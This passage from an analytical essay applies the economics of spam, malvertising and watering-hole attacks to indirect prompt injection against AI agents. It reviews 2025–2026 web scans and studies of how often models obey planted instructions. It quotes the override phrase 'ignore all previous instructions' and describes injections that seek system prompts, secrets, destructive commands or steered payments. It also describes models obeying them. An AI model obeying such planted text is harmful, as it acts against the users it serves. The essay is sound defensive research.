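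Researchers have mostly measured how often models follow planted instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested 13 models on 100 instructions that people had planted on the web, asking the models to summarise the pages that contained them. Small models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of trials, large ones in 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed-source ones in 0.6%. Models followed it more often when they received the page as plain text (3.9%) than when they received its HTML code (1.1%), which can reveal that a passage is hidden from human readers. Some of that difference arose because the code was too long for some models to process. A model that only summarises pages can't spend money, so these rates don't measure the other conditions.

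Skilled attackers do better against some models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to get agents to do something harmful and conceal it. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. But unlike someone who plants text on a web page, they could see the agent's whole conversation.

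An agent that can make payments is more useful to an attacker who plants instructions in what it reads, and may also make the gains easier to keep. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examines Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses a cryptographic signature to show that a purchase has been authorised. Instructions hidden in a product description can change which product the agent prefers before anything is signed. The signature is then valid, but the purchase isn't what the user wanted. This resembles scams where victims make the payment themselves, because the order comes from the right account with the right credentials.

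Whether the planter keeps the money then depends on how easily users can get such payments reversed. Banks and payment firms have reason to be cautious, the same one Florêncio and Herley identified. If they refunded every payment a user blamed on an injection, a dishonest user could have an agent pay an accomplice and then claim that a web page had tricked the agent.

Some planters could avoid the problem by taking nothing from the victim's account. Wang and Saxena imagine an attacker who trades ahead of the agents that false news will mislead, and makes an estimated $10 per agent in his own brokerage account. He needs no mule, and there is no transfer to reverse. In their simulation, which covered two months of rising prices, an agent he tricked into buying ended up no worse off than one he left alone, so its owner might never notice.

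### Crude injections and weak agents

A crude injection, with simple and familiar wording, seems to work mostly on agents built on weaker models, much as the scam letter draws mostly gullible readers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attacks that had succeeded against the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had succeeded against vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones.

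But the planter has little to gain from this selection. The scammer puts sensible readers off because dealing with their replies would take him hours, whereas an agent that reads a planted page and ignores it makes no extra work for the planter. With C at zero, the best slope in Herley's model is also zero, so the planter should try every agent with the most effective wording available. A crude injection is more likely to be a sign of little effort than of deliberate filtering.

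A model that is easy to fool is also not necessarily a valuable target. A gullible person often has a bank account, but a weak model may only summarise pages for a search tool. Companies that let agents spend money have good reason to choose models that are harder to fool.

Selection becomes worthwhile when somebody has to finish the attack by hand. If an obedient agent sends the planter a password, he still has to log in, look for something valuable and perhaps find a money mule. Herley's condition then applies to the agents that obeyed, rather than to all those that read the page. If following up costs $1 and a success brings a net gain of $99, following up on every obedient agent is profitable only if more than one in 100 leads to a success. This planter should select agents by what they can do, for instance by writing an instruction that only an agent with a payment tool can carry out.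 He could also hand the follow-up to a language model, as Carlini and colleagues expect criminals to do. That would lower the follow-up cost, C, and make careful selection less important for both scam letters and injections.

Agents that don't obey an injection may still harm the planter if they report the page. In trials by Khodayari and colleagues, closed-source models pointed out the injection 25.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% for small models. If AI companies used such warnings to block pages, those with crude wording could be blocked sooner. The planter would then have a reason to avoid the obvious tricks that the scammer has a reason to use.

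### What to expect as agents gain payment powers

As long as few agents can pay for things or reach valuable accounts, injections written to profit from theft should be rare compared with those written by pranksters and by site owners who want a flattering summary. Pranksters and site owners only need an agent to read the injected instructions and follow them.

Theft will probably become more common as more agents gain the ability to make payments, even if the number of agents stays the same. The growth could be steep where a person has to follow up each success, because in Herley's model a tenfold rise in the density of viable victims produces far more than ten times as many actual victims. Thieves will probably also prefer agents that can make fast, irreversible payments over agents that manage larger sums in accounts with slow withdrawals, just as phishers preferred PayPal.

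These predictions are harder to test because planting a payment instruction costs so little. Anyone with a website can add one in case a suitable agent visits, so a few scattered attempts would be consistent with Herley's model even if hardly any succeeded. The model would be harder to reconcile with thieves who kept spending heavily on refining their wording and drawing agents to their pages while very few agents could pay.

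## Malicious advertisements and watering holes: planting content where victims will come

Spammers and scam-letter writers send their text to each victim. Other attackers put malicious content on a web page and wait for visitors, much as someone planting a prompt injection leaves instructions on a page for AI agents to read. In malvertising, attackers spread the content through networks that place ads on other people's websites. In a watering-hole attack, they break into a website because their intended victims visit it, like a predator waiting where animals come to drink.

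Many of these attacks use a drive-by download, in which a page exploits a flaw in the visitor's browser to install malware without a click. Herley classes drive-by downloads as scalable because one page can attack any number of visitors. But the attacker first has to pay for visitors or break into a site that already has them, and these two methods have quite different costs.

### How an advertisement becomes an attack

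A website owner sets aside part of a page and lets an advertising network fill it. Advertisers pay the network, and the network pays the owner each time a visitor sees or clicks an advertisement. The owner generally trusts the network to supply harmless content.

An industry group quoted by Virus Bulletin (2013) described two ways attackers get into this system. Some invent a company, pay up front and tell the network that their campaign is urgent. Others steal the login details for an advertising server and tamper with advertisements already running there, which honest businesses have paid for. Either way, the attackers no longer need to lure anyone to their own website, as the security researcher Apostolis Zarras explained to SecurityWeek.

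When a visitor opens the page, the advertisement may attack the browser directly, prompt the visitor to install malware disguised as required software, or redirect the whole browser window to another site.

An advertising network that has bought a slot on a page can also auction it again to another network, which can do the same. A website owner who deals only with a reputable network can therefore display an advertisement from a disreputable one.

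### About one advertisement in a hundred

Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues collected 673,596 different advertisements over three months to measure how common malicious ones were (*The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue*, 2014). An automated browser visited tens of thousands of websites every day and reloaded each page five times, because the advertisements changed. The sites included the 10,000 most popular on the web, the bottom 10,000 of the top million, and a random selection.

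The researchers ran each advertisement's code in an emulated browser to look for attacks, and scanned any software the advertisement offered with 51 antivirus products. They also checked the domains that served the advertisements against 49 blacklists, and counted a domain as malicious only if it was on more than five of them.

The researchers found 6,601 incidents, or about one for every hundred advertisements. Blacklisted domains accounted for nearly three-quarters of these and malicious programs for only 68, so the figure mostly reflects which domains an advertisement was connected to rather than what it would have done to a visitor. They also included pages that an antivirus company had previously seen behaving maliciously, which may have raised the rate.

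At a few networks, more than a third of the advertisements were malicious. Most of the networks with a problem were small, but one supplied almost 3% of all the advertisements in the study and a significant share of the malicious ones. Resale helped the worst networks find advertising space. A slot could change hands up to 15 times before a harmless advertisement filled it, and up to 30 times before a malicious one did. Resale chains longer than 15 made up only 2% of the malicious cases, and their last auctions typically involved only networks that the researchers had caught carrying malicious advertisements.

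The attackers did not seem to care much which websites displayed their advertisements. The 10,000 most popular sites displayed 82.3% of the malicious advertisements, but also 76.6% of all advertisements. Zarras and colleagues conclude that attackers wanted as many infections as possible, wherever these came from. The least popular sites were somewhat safer, with 11.6% of all advertisements but 6.2% of the malicious ones.

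Malicious advertisements on a popular site can infect many computers quickly. Yahoo's website displayed them for several days around New Year 2014. At a typical infection rate of 9%, they would have infected about 27,000 computers an hour, which implies that about 300,000 visitors an hour were exposed. Without advertisements, an attacker would have had to break into the home page of a major website to reach so many people so fast. Li, Zhang and colleagues found in *Knowing Your Enemy* that attackers had also infiltrated another large advertising network, Google's DoubleClick.

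### Buying visits and selling infected computers

Criminals who wanted infected computers could leave most of this work to specialists. Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Manufacturing Compromise*, describe a market in ready-made browser attacks, based on 77,000 malicious web addresses and more than 10,000 malware programs. The work passed through several hands:

1. A website owner, or someone who had hacked a website, sent its visitors to a traffic buyer, who paid for them by the thousand.
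2. The traffic buyer forwarded the visitors to a server running an exploit kit, a software package that examined each browser and chose an attack likely to work on it. The kit's author sold or rented it out and, with rentals, kept the attacks up to date.
3. If the attack succeeded, the server installed whatever malware a client had supplied. The client paid for each infected computer.
4. The client then tried to make money from the computer, for instance by stealing passwords or selling its owner fake antivirus software.

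The client didn't need to know anything about browser flaws. One kit, Blackhole, accounted for 29% of the malicious addresses, and many criminals used it to spread their own malware.

Grier and colleagues give prices for visits and kits. Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011) give prices for infected computers in *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, a study of four of the services that sold them.

| What the buyer got | Price |
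|---|---|
| Licence to use the Phoenix exploit kit on one domain | $400 in 2009, later from $2,200 |
| Rental of a server running Blackhole | $50 for an hour to $500 for a month |
| 1,000 visits, of any quality | $0.80 to $3.00 |
| 1,000 infected computers in the most popular countries, such as the US and UK | $100 to $180 |
| 1,000 infected computers in the least popular countries, mostly in Asia | $7 to $8 |

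Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that it infected 9% to 14% of visitors. At those rates, buying enough visits to infect a thousand computers would cost between $6 and $33, and the infected computers would sell for at least $100 at US prices. Even with the most expensive visits, the lowest infection rate and the lowest US price, a criminal would make $6 on every thousand visits, enough to cover a month's rental of Blackhole after about 83,000 visits.

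The same criminal would lose money on visitors from the cheapest countries. A thousand visits would infect 90 computers, worth about 63 cents in total, and even the cheapest visits cost more than that. These sums combine prices from different services and years and ignore the middleman's share, but they show why buyers cared where visitors lived.

Sellers could make more money by selling the same infected computer repeatedly. Caballero and colleagues saw services install several clients' malware on one machine, although each additional program made the owner more likely to notice and clean the machine. Some suppliers of infected computers apparently also bought computers from the same service to profit from price differences. The market was important to malware distributors, since 12 of the 20 most widespread malware families used such services.

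Buying visits doesn't fit neatly into either of Herley's two categories. Twice as many visits cost about twice as much, as in a targeted attack, but the attacker does no extra work for each one. If a visit costs $0.003, the attack is profitable when the average visitor brings in more than that, and the fixed cost of the kit soon becomes unimportant.

### Choosing an audience without choosing individuals

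Advertising and traffic services also let attackers narrow their audience by place, device or interest, without finding out who anyone is.

Location was the simplest way to select victims. Traffbiz, a Russian service described by Grier and colleagues, paid website owners $1.60 for every thousand visits from Russia. It sent those visitors to the Blackhole exploit kit and showed everyone else an ordinary banner. Buyers of infected computers could also choose the country, and Caballero and colleagues found malware whose distributors bought only in the US or only in the UK.

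Exploit kits selected victims by device, because an attack on one version of a browser or plugin is useless against another. The kit checked the device automatically during the visit, at no extra cost to the attacker.

Search advertisements let an attacker select victims by interest. Darktrace describes criminals who made fake download pages for PuTTY, a program that system administrators use to control other computers. Paid Google advertisements can put such a page above the ordinary search results. Someone who searches for an administrator's tool is much more likely than the average web user to have access to a company's servers, so the attacker has less research to do to find valuable victims.

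Attackers can also screen the people who click. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a service that helps scammers get past Google's review of advertisements by showing reviewers and security companies a harmless page. The service scores each visitor and blocks those who arrive through data centres or VPNs. One campaign let through 10 of 1,676 visitors. If it had paid $1 per click, it would have spent about $168 for each person who saw the scam. Such strict screening makes sense only if victims are very profitable or if discovery would be very expensive.

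### The Polish regulator's website

In early 2017, a Polish bank found unfamiliar malware on several of its computers and told other banks what to look for, and some of them found it too. According to BadCyber's *Several Polish banks hacked, information stolen by unknown attackers*, the likely source was the website of the Polish Financial Supervision Authority, which regulates the banks.

Bank employees commonly visit the regulator's site, as IBTimes UK's *Lazarus* points out, so by breaking into that one public website the attackers could reach computers inside many well-defended banks. They did the same elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Banks around the world targeted in watering hole attacks* reports that researchers at the defence company BAE Systems also found malicious code on the websites of Mexico's banking regulator and a state-owned bank in Uruguay.

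The attackers had made a small change to one of the Polish site's script files. From 7 October 2016, the altered file made visitors' browsers load content from another website, which held an exploit kit. The kit checked each visitor's IP address against a list. Visitors whose addresses were not on the list saw the regulator's site as usual and received no malware.

The list was short. Symantec's *Attackers target dozens of global banks with new malware* (2017) counted about 150 addresses, which belonged to 104 organisations, almost all of them banks, in 31 countries. BAE Systems found 255 entries, each covering a block of up to 256 neighbouring addresses. Even on that count, the kit would have attacked visitors from at most about 65,000 addresses worldwide.

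At least a few of Poland's twenty or so commercial banks confirmed infections. In some cases the attackers gained control of important servers, and some banks found that large amounts of encrypted data had left their networks. Neither BadCyber nor Symantec knew of any stolen money. Symantec later found several similarities with earlier attacks by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and thought there was a reasonable possibility that Lazarus was responsible. The US Department of Justice has since accused a North Korean group of using watering holes, among other methods, in attempts to steal at least $1 billion from banks.

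An earlier campaign, in 2012, gives a better idea of how many people such an attack exposes. Attackers broke into websites whose audiences lived in particular regions, including a Massachusetts bank's site. Lemos (2012), in *Government Agencies, Utilities Among Targets of 'VOHO' Cyber-Spy Attacks*, calls the campaign "semi-targeted". Help Net Security's *"Watering hole" sites crucial to new cyber espionage campaign* reports that the hacked sites redirected 32,160 computers at 731 organisations, of which 3,934 (12%) downloaded the malicious files, a rate similar to Blackhole's. The attackers selected computers by operating system and browser version, rather than by employer as in Poland, so they had thousands of infected machines to sort through.

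### A fixed cost, free exposure and a short list

Breaking into the regulator's website cost the attackers the same whether a thousand people or a million visited it. After that, each visitor was free. Work that grew with the number of victims began only once they were inside a bank and had to explore its network. If F is the cost of breaking into the site, P the number of organisations pursued and c the cost of pursuing each one, then:

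total cost = F + c × P

The number of people exposed does not appear in this formula. Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 breaking into a site and $5,000 on each of ten organisations. The total is $70,000 however many people visit the site, and one success worth more than that makes the attack profitable.

Choosing the right site also makes it easier to find viable targets. Herley's attacker needed a feature about 500 times as common among viable targets as among other people, because only one person in 10,000 was viable. If one in 200 visitors to a website is viable, a feature about ten times as common is enough. An IP address registered to a bank is probably far more distinctive than that, and the attacker can check it automatically.

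Exposing visitors to malicious code is free but risky, since any of them might be a security researcher or have software that raises an alarm. In the mass market that Grier and colleagues studied, websites hosting exploit kits typically lasted only 2.5 hours, partly because defenders kept blocking them. The Polish regulator's site contained the malicious code for about four months. The short list of addresses probably helped, because it hid the attack from nearly everyone who could have reported it.

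Long-lived watering holes seem to be common. In *Catching Predators at Watering Holes*, Alrwais, Yuan and colleagues looked for sudden changes in more than five years of records from 61,000 websites, most of them picked from one company's browsing logs. They found 17 unreported watering holes, when only 29 were publicly known. Some had lasted for years. Attackers had repeatedly broken into political websites, apparently because these were less well protected than companies' sites. In one case, the attackers installed no malware but used a flaw in popular Chinese websites to collect the names and email addresses of people who visited a press-freedom group's site.

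Few cases are known, so it is hard to say how often such attacks succeed or what they cost. Attackers who filter visitors carefully are also the least likely to be counted.

### The same methods since 2024

Watering holes are still in use. APNIC's *Recent cases of watering hole attacks* (2025) warns that defenders may overlook them because attacks on VPNs and firewalls now get so much attention. It describes a 2023 attack in which a media-related website made visitors' browsers download a file that the visitors then had to open themselves. Thailand4's *Kaspersky uncovers new Lazarus-led cyberattacks targeting South Korean supply chains* (2025) reports that attackers combined a watering hole with flaws in widely used local software to attack at least six South Korean organisations.

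The trade in visitors has also continued. Kim and McEoin describe VexTrio, a broker that takes visitors from at least 60 partners, including two well-known malware operations, and sends those visitors wherever it can earn the most. Other criminals use ordinary advertising software to sort visitors. In late 2025, Infoblox noticed a large increase in traffic linked to one such product, Keitaro. A single operator was using it to send selected visitors to gambling sites and everyone else to an imitation of a small games company's website. In a separate investigation with the advertising security company Confiant, Infoblox found that 96% of the spam campaigns with links to Keitaro led to pages that empty cryptocurrency wallets.

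Many of these recent attacks depend on persuading a person to download a file or hand over money, whereas Blackhole needed only a browser with a known flaw. A few cases can't establish a trend, but if silent attacks on browsers have become harder, agents may give attackers another way to attack silently. A planted instruction can work without any action by the user, as long as the agent obeys it.

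Recent prices for infected computers are harder to find than examples of the trade. In 2016, *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* found that makers of unwanted software, which is intrusive but sold more or less openly, paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation. The networks that distributed it drove more than 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. Some people who plant promotional text for AI systems may have more in common with this business than with thieves.

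### Where planters should put their instructions

Given these costs, planters who want to reach many agents will probably look for pages that agents already read. Web traffic is very uneven. In the traffic Grier and colleagues examined, the typical hacked website received about 30 lookups a day, while the top 1% each received more than 22,548. Getting text onto one popular page can be more useful than putting it on hundreds of obscure ones. The pages most popular with agents may be documentation, reviews, discussion threads and code repositories rather than the sites that attract the most people. Planters can post on many of these pages without hacking them.

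Planters will probably also buy or hijack placement, but buying visits makes little sense while most visitors are human. Suppose again a planted instruction earns $0.002 each time an agent reads it. At $0.80 per thousand, each visit costs $0.0008, so the planter breaks even only if 40% of visitors are agents. At $3.00 per thousand, the planter loses money even if every visitor is an agent. Advertising networks also try to detect automated visitors, because criminals use bots to generate fake clicks. Paid placement should therefore appear first where an agent's actions are worth much more than a fraction of a cent, such as in searches for products or business software. For now, hijacking a page or pushing one up the search rankings looks like a better investment.

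Planters will probably use the choice of site or the wording of the text to select victims, as the attackers in Poland used a list of addresses. A planter who wants to target accountants' agents can put instructions on a page about tax software without knowing any accountant's name. He can also add one sentence telling an agent to act only if it can make payments or works for a certain company, which leaves the checking to the agent.

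Conditional text may even work where the older filters fail. An agent that runs in an AI company's data centre visits websites from that company's IP addresses, which don't reveal the user's employer, and scammers who block visitors from data centres would block the agent too. But the agent may know a good deal about its user from the task, the mailbox or the files it has open. However, anyone who obtains the text can read the condition and see who the attacker is targeting, whereas the Polish exploit kit kept its list on a server. The attacker could show the text only to visitors that look like agents, but defenders could get around this by imitating one.

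Finding that attackers carefully researched individual users when a well-chosen page would have reached the same people would count against these predictions. So would finding that most injections sat on pages with hardly any visitors and that attackers made no attempt to draw agents there. That would suggest that attackers were using whatever pages they already controlled instead of choosing pages for their reach.

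## What scans of the public web found in 2025 and 2026

If planted instructions follow the economics of spam, most of them should be generic text that planters reuse, and attempts at theft should stay rare as long as few agents can make payments. Testing this requires counting the instructions people have planted, which is easiest on the public web because anyone can search its archives. Khodayari and colleagues published the most detailed count in April 2026. Google published a shorter one the same month, and the security company Palo Alto Networks had described its own detections in March.

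### Searching 1.2 billion pages for known phrases

The organisation Common Crawl copies billions of web pages in each crawl and lets anyone download the copies. Khodayari and colleagues scanned about half of its October 2025 crawl, a sample of 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The researchers searched for phrases because running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much. They collected phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" from research papers, industry reports and published attacks, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to make 3,963 variants. These appeared 27,860 times in the crawl.

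More than half of the matches were not injections, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped the matches by wording and position, looked at pages from the groups, and kept only text that functioned as an instruction to an AI system, except in HTTP headers, the technical information that a web server sends with a page and browsers don't display. Ordinary headers contain nothing like these phrases, so the reviewers counted every match there as an injection.

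They ended up with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 pages in every million.

Khodayari and colleagues then added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, search services that find servers by scanning the internet instead of following links. They searched only for servers that matched their phrases, so the extra cases can't show how common injections are. But the additions bring the collection to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts, which gives a better idea of what the people planting them want.

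### Site owners writing on their own pages

Website operators planted 80.6% of the injections found in the crawl. Third parties whose material a platform publishes, such as employers advertising jobs, planted 17.6%. Commenters on forums, blogs and social media planted the remaining 1.8%.

Commenters account for a larger share if one counts hosts. They left injections on 81 hosts, compared with 179 for site owners and 25 for the third parties. More than half of the owners' injections were in headers. An owner can add the same header to thousands of pages with one change to the server's settings, while a commenter has to write each injection individually.

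Most people who planted injections hid them from human visitors. About 70% of the injections in the whole collection were in places that browsers never display, such as headers and programmers' comments. The researchers could see only 236 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary parts of a page when they opened the pages in January 2026. Many of the others were the same colour as the background or covered by something else on the page. A site owner can therefore plant an instruction without putting off customers.

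The injections were also old. The Internet Archive had earlier copies of most of the pages, and 66% of the copies from October 2024 already contained an injection. Websites hosting exploit kits typically lasted only hours, partly because defenders blocked them, but hardly anyone seems to be hunting for planted instructions in the same way, and it costs the owner nothing to leave them up. (The 66% covers only injections that were still there in October 2025, so it doesn't show how many others had come and gone.)

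Most of the people who planted these injections don't seem to have been trying to reach as many agents as possible. A site owner who wants to annoy scrapers, for example, cares only about the ones that visit his own site. Injections were least common on the 10,000 most popular domains and much more common below the 100,000th place. The history of malvertising suggests that attackers should choose pages for their reach, which would produce the opposite pattern. Job-listing and shopping sites fit that prediction better, since they had raised rates even at some of the higher ranks, and outsiders can post on many of them.

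### Much disruption and very little theft

Two researchers read groups of similar injections and labelled each group by its purpose. An injection could have several labels, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on this page |
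| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal confidential instructions or passwords |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the same people often do both. There were 2,042 hosts in total, so at least 1,617 must have had injections with both labels. One text tells AI systems to return random numbers and adds that anyone who trains a model on the site agrees to give up all their intellectual property. Its author is clearly angry about scraping and wants the random numbers to make the scraped text useless.

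Some people who plant injections to expose bots have a more practical purpose. Employers hide a line in a job advertisement so they can spot applications written by AI agents. Traps set by other people account for 598 injections on 18 hosts. One trap contains an instruction for the agent to visit a certain address and report the name of its model and the sum of two numbers. Whoever set it can count the agents that obey, which most researchers can't do outside a laboratory.

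There were only 13 attempts at data theft, and they were not very serious. Nine were requests for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One person who asked for a copy of the agent's prompt by email also asked for a limerick about cheese. The other four attempts were requests for secrets such as the keys that let a program use a paid service.

Promotion was more than a hundred times as common as theft. The ratio falls to about fourteen to one when counted by host, because 541 of the promotional texts came from a single website. Either ratio is what one would expect if few agents can yet do anything a thief could profit from.

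Another 157 injections were instructions to run destructive commands, such as wiping a disk or a database. They would do damage if an agent with the right access obeyed, but whoever planted them would gain nothing.

### Reuse, and what kind

To measure reuse, Khodayari and colleagues replaced numbers and other variable parts with placeholders and grouped texts that shared most of their words. This reduced the 15,387 injections to 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections. Another 144 templates appeared only once.

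That seems to confirm the prediction that planters reuse generic text. But the prediction was about unrelated pages, and most of the common templates were not widely spread. The six largest account for 61% of all the injections:

| What the text asks for | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 3,504 | 373 |
| A story on a given subject | 1,463 | 2 |
| Sending the user to another website | 1,262 | 1 |
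| Stopping with an error | 1,181 | 5 |
| A fixed text, repeated indefinitely | 1,023 | 1,018 |
| An editorial on a given subject | 998 | 12 |

Four of these templates each appeared on a dozen hosts or fewer. Together they made up almost a third of the collection but came from at most 20 websites, so much of the reuse is sites repeating their own text.

The template on 1,018 hosts may also have a single source. Khodayari and colleagues found an unusual header called X-LLM on 1,017 hosts, and the counts are so close that nearly every copy of the template was probably in that header. A single hosting company or piece of server software could have produced them all. If so, half of the hosts in the collection reflect a single planter's decision.

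The request for random numbers fits the prediction best, since it appears on 373 hosts. It is less clear why it spread. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, take templates shared across domains as a sign of "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination in their data. I expect the request for random numbers spread by copying, because nobody earns anything from it and site owners who dislike scrapers read each other's advice.

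That explanation is a guess. The published counts establish the 373 hosts, but not what kinds of page these were or who copied whom.

The findings fit the rest of the prediction better. Any language model could follow nearly all of the instructions. Some address a type of agent, such as one that screens job applicants, and headers on three hosts address ChatGPT or OpenAI by name. Khodayari and colleagues report no category of injection that singles out one person's or one company's agent. Where the wording varies, the changes often look mechanical. For example, the story template stays the same from page to page while the subject changes from a tiger to a unicorn, much as Storm's software filled in its spam templates.

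This is still weak support for a theory about attackers who want money, because most of the people who planted these injections weren't trying to make any. Someone annoyed by scrapers would write generic text regardless of the economics of crime.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of these injections. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

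| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The smallest models followed 8.0% of the injections they received as plain text, while the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%.

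The HTML code was too long for some models, but that explains only a little of its lower rate. Excluding the trials that failed for this reason raises the rate from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still far below the 3.9% for plain text.

In six trials, the model warned about the planted instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates don't give the probability that an agent will obey the next injection it encounters. The sample included each wording only once, so an injection found on thousands of pages counted the same as one found on a single page. Summarising is also a harmless task, and a model that ignores a request for random numbers might respond differently to a plausible instruction about a purchase. Khodayari and colleagues expect that other tasks could make models either more or less susceptible.

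The figures suggest that someone who plants an injection and waits for agents to come across it by chance gains little. An agent that read pages at random from the crawl would find an injection on 8 in every million. If it obeyed 1.6% of those injections, it would obey one about once in every 8 million pages, and most of the time it would then print nonsense.

A small test suggests that the user's wording also affects whether agents obey injected instructions. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models in Claude Code, an agent for programmers. The agents did not act on her test headers when they came across them during everyday jobs, such as checking whether a site was online. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs are too few for a reliable rate, but users do give agents such permission,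 for instance when they ask one to install software by following a page's instructions.

### Google's scan and Palo Alto Networks' detections

Google also searched Common Crawl for known phrases. It then used its Gemini model to check whether each passage fitted the rest of its page, and people reviewed the results. Google published examples without totals, so its findings can't confirm the rates above, but they show a similar mixture of mostly pranks, promotion, advice to AI systems and attempts to keep them away.

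The malicious examples were crude. One attempt at data theft was a site owner's experiment, and Google thought a command to delete a user's files was unlikely to work. Google found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as copies of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. A search for known wording should be fairly good at finding such copies, so this result is evidence that they were rare. The most elaborate text Google describes was promotional, and marketing software had apparently generated it.

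Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. The increase is poor evidence of growing criminal income, because a 32% rise can be as small as 50 to 66 injections and the category includes destructive pranks as well as theft. Google expects more attacks and more sophisticated ones, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper.

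Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, paints a darker picture in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026). It describes injections as "actively weaponized" and gives this breakdown of what planters wanted:

| Aim | Share |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant output | 28.6% |
| Destroying data | 14.2% |
| Getting past an automated content moderator | 9.5% in the text, 5.5% in the chart |
| Keeping AI systems away | 8.1% |
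| Promoting a malicious website | 8.1% |
| Unauthorised payments | 6.2% |
| Other | 24.8% |

The higher figure for content moderators is probably correct, since the shares then add up to 99.5% instead of 95.5%. This category includes a scam advertisement with hidden instructions for an AI reviewer.

Destructive commands make up 14.2% of Unit 42's cases but only 1% of those that Khodayari and colleagues collected. Part of the gap is due to headers, which supplied half of the academic collection but aren't in Unit 42's list of delivery methods. Even without headers, destructive commands would make up at most 2% of the academic collection. The sources also differ. Unit 42 used detections from a security company's own monitoring, which presumably picks up more malicious pages than a general crawl does. Unit 42 doesn't state how many pages it found, so the 6.2% of its cases that involve payments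 could be a handful of sites or hundreds.

Unit 42 and Google may disagree mainly about how to classify what is on the web. Unit 42 grades an injection by the harm it would do if it worked, so a hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical. Google judged similar lines to be pranks and experiments. One of Unit 42's critical cases combines commands to wipe and crash a machine with a demand to stop scraping the site, which makes its author look more like an angry site owner than a criminal.

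### Later scans in 2026

Scans from the second half of 2026 found many more sites with text written for AI systems, but few that tried to hijack them. Andrews, who works for the security company Signals Corps, searched the headers of 217 million pages from Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl and found 7,959 sites with a header meant for AI. Most of these headers direct agents to another resource. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks.

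X-AI, the header that Khodayari and colleagues saw most often, was still the most common a year later, appearing on 24 of the 30 sites. There is no sign of rapid growth. Khodayari and colleagues found injections by site owners, in headers or elsewhere, on 179 hosts in a sample more than five times as large. But the two searches used different keywords, so only a very large change would have been noticeable.

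Many sites also publish a file called llms.txt, which offers information to language models and agents. The file is a good place to plant an injection that machines will read and people are unlikely to notice, but Andrews's company found attempts on only two of the 113,457 sites whose files it read. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* likewise reports only a few injections. A plugin generated two-thirds of the 584,107 files it covers, so many site owners may not have written any of the text themselves. Owners who want to promote themselves also don't need tricks, because the file exists to tell AI systems about the site.

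Criminals are still interested in prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. People have also seen injections on social media, which Google left for a separate study. That study does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

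### What a search for known phrases misses

All these scans are better at finding crude injections than good ones. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tell the model to abandon its current task, but they had searched for phrases that do this. A landlord who writes that AI assistants should recommend his apartment to every applicant might not match any of the 3,963 phrases they used. Neither would an instruction in another language or inside an image. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower limit.

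The scans could miss mass attacks as well as targeted ones. The same fluent promotional text could be on thousands of pages without any of the scans detecting it, so the web may contain more generic injections, and better written ones, than the scans found.

Targeted attacks are harder still to find, because they are most likely to be in places the archives don't cover. Common Crawl doesn't contain anyone's email, calendar or shared files, and it skips pages that require a login. An attacker using those channels can know who will read the text, and by Herley's reasoning that is where one would expect effort against individual victims. The lack of targeted injections in a web archive therefore doesn't show whether such attacks are rare or common.

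A website can also show an injection only to chosen agents. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Sorting visitors is evidently easy, and an attacker could use the same method to give the crawler a clean page. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were missing. They had to reload pages by hand because a site might have been showing automated browsers something different.

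Even a perfect scan would give targeted attacks little weight, because it counts pages and a targeted attack may need only one. In late 2016, a census of hacked websites would have listed the Polish financial regulator's site, which was used in a targeted attack, once among many thousands of sites spreading ordinary malware.

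## Hidden prompts for automated reviewers, recruiters and search assistants

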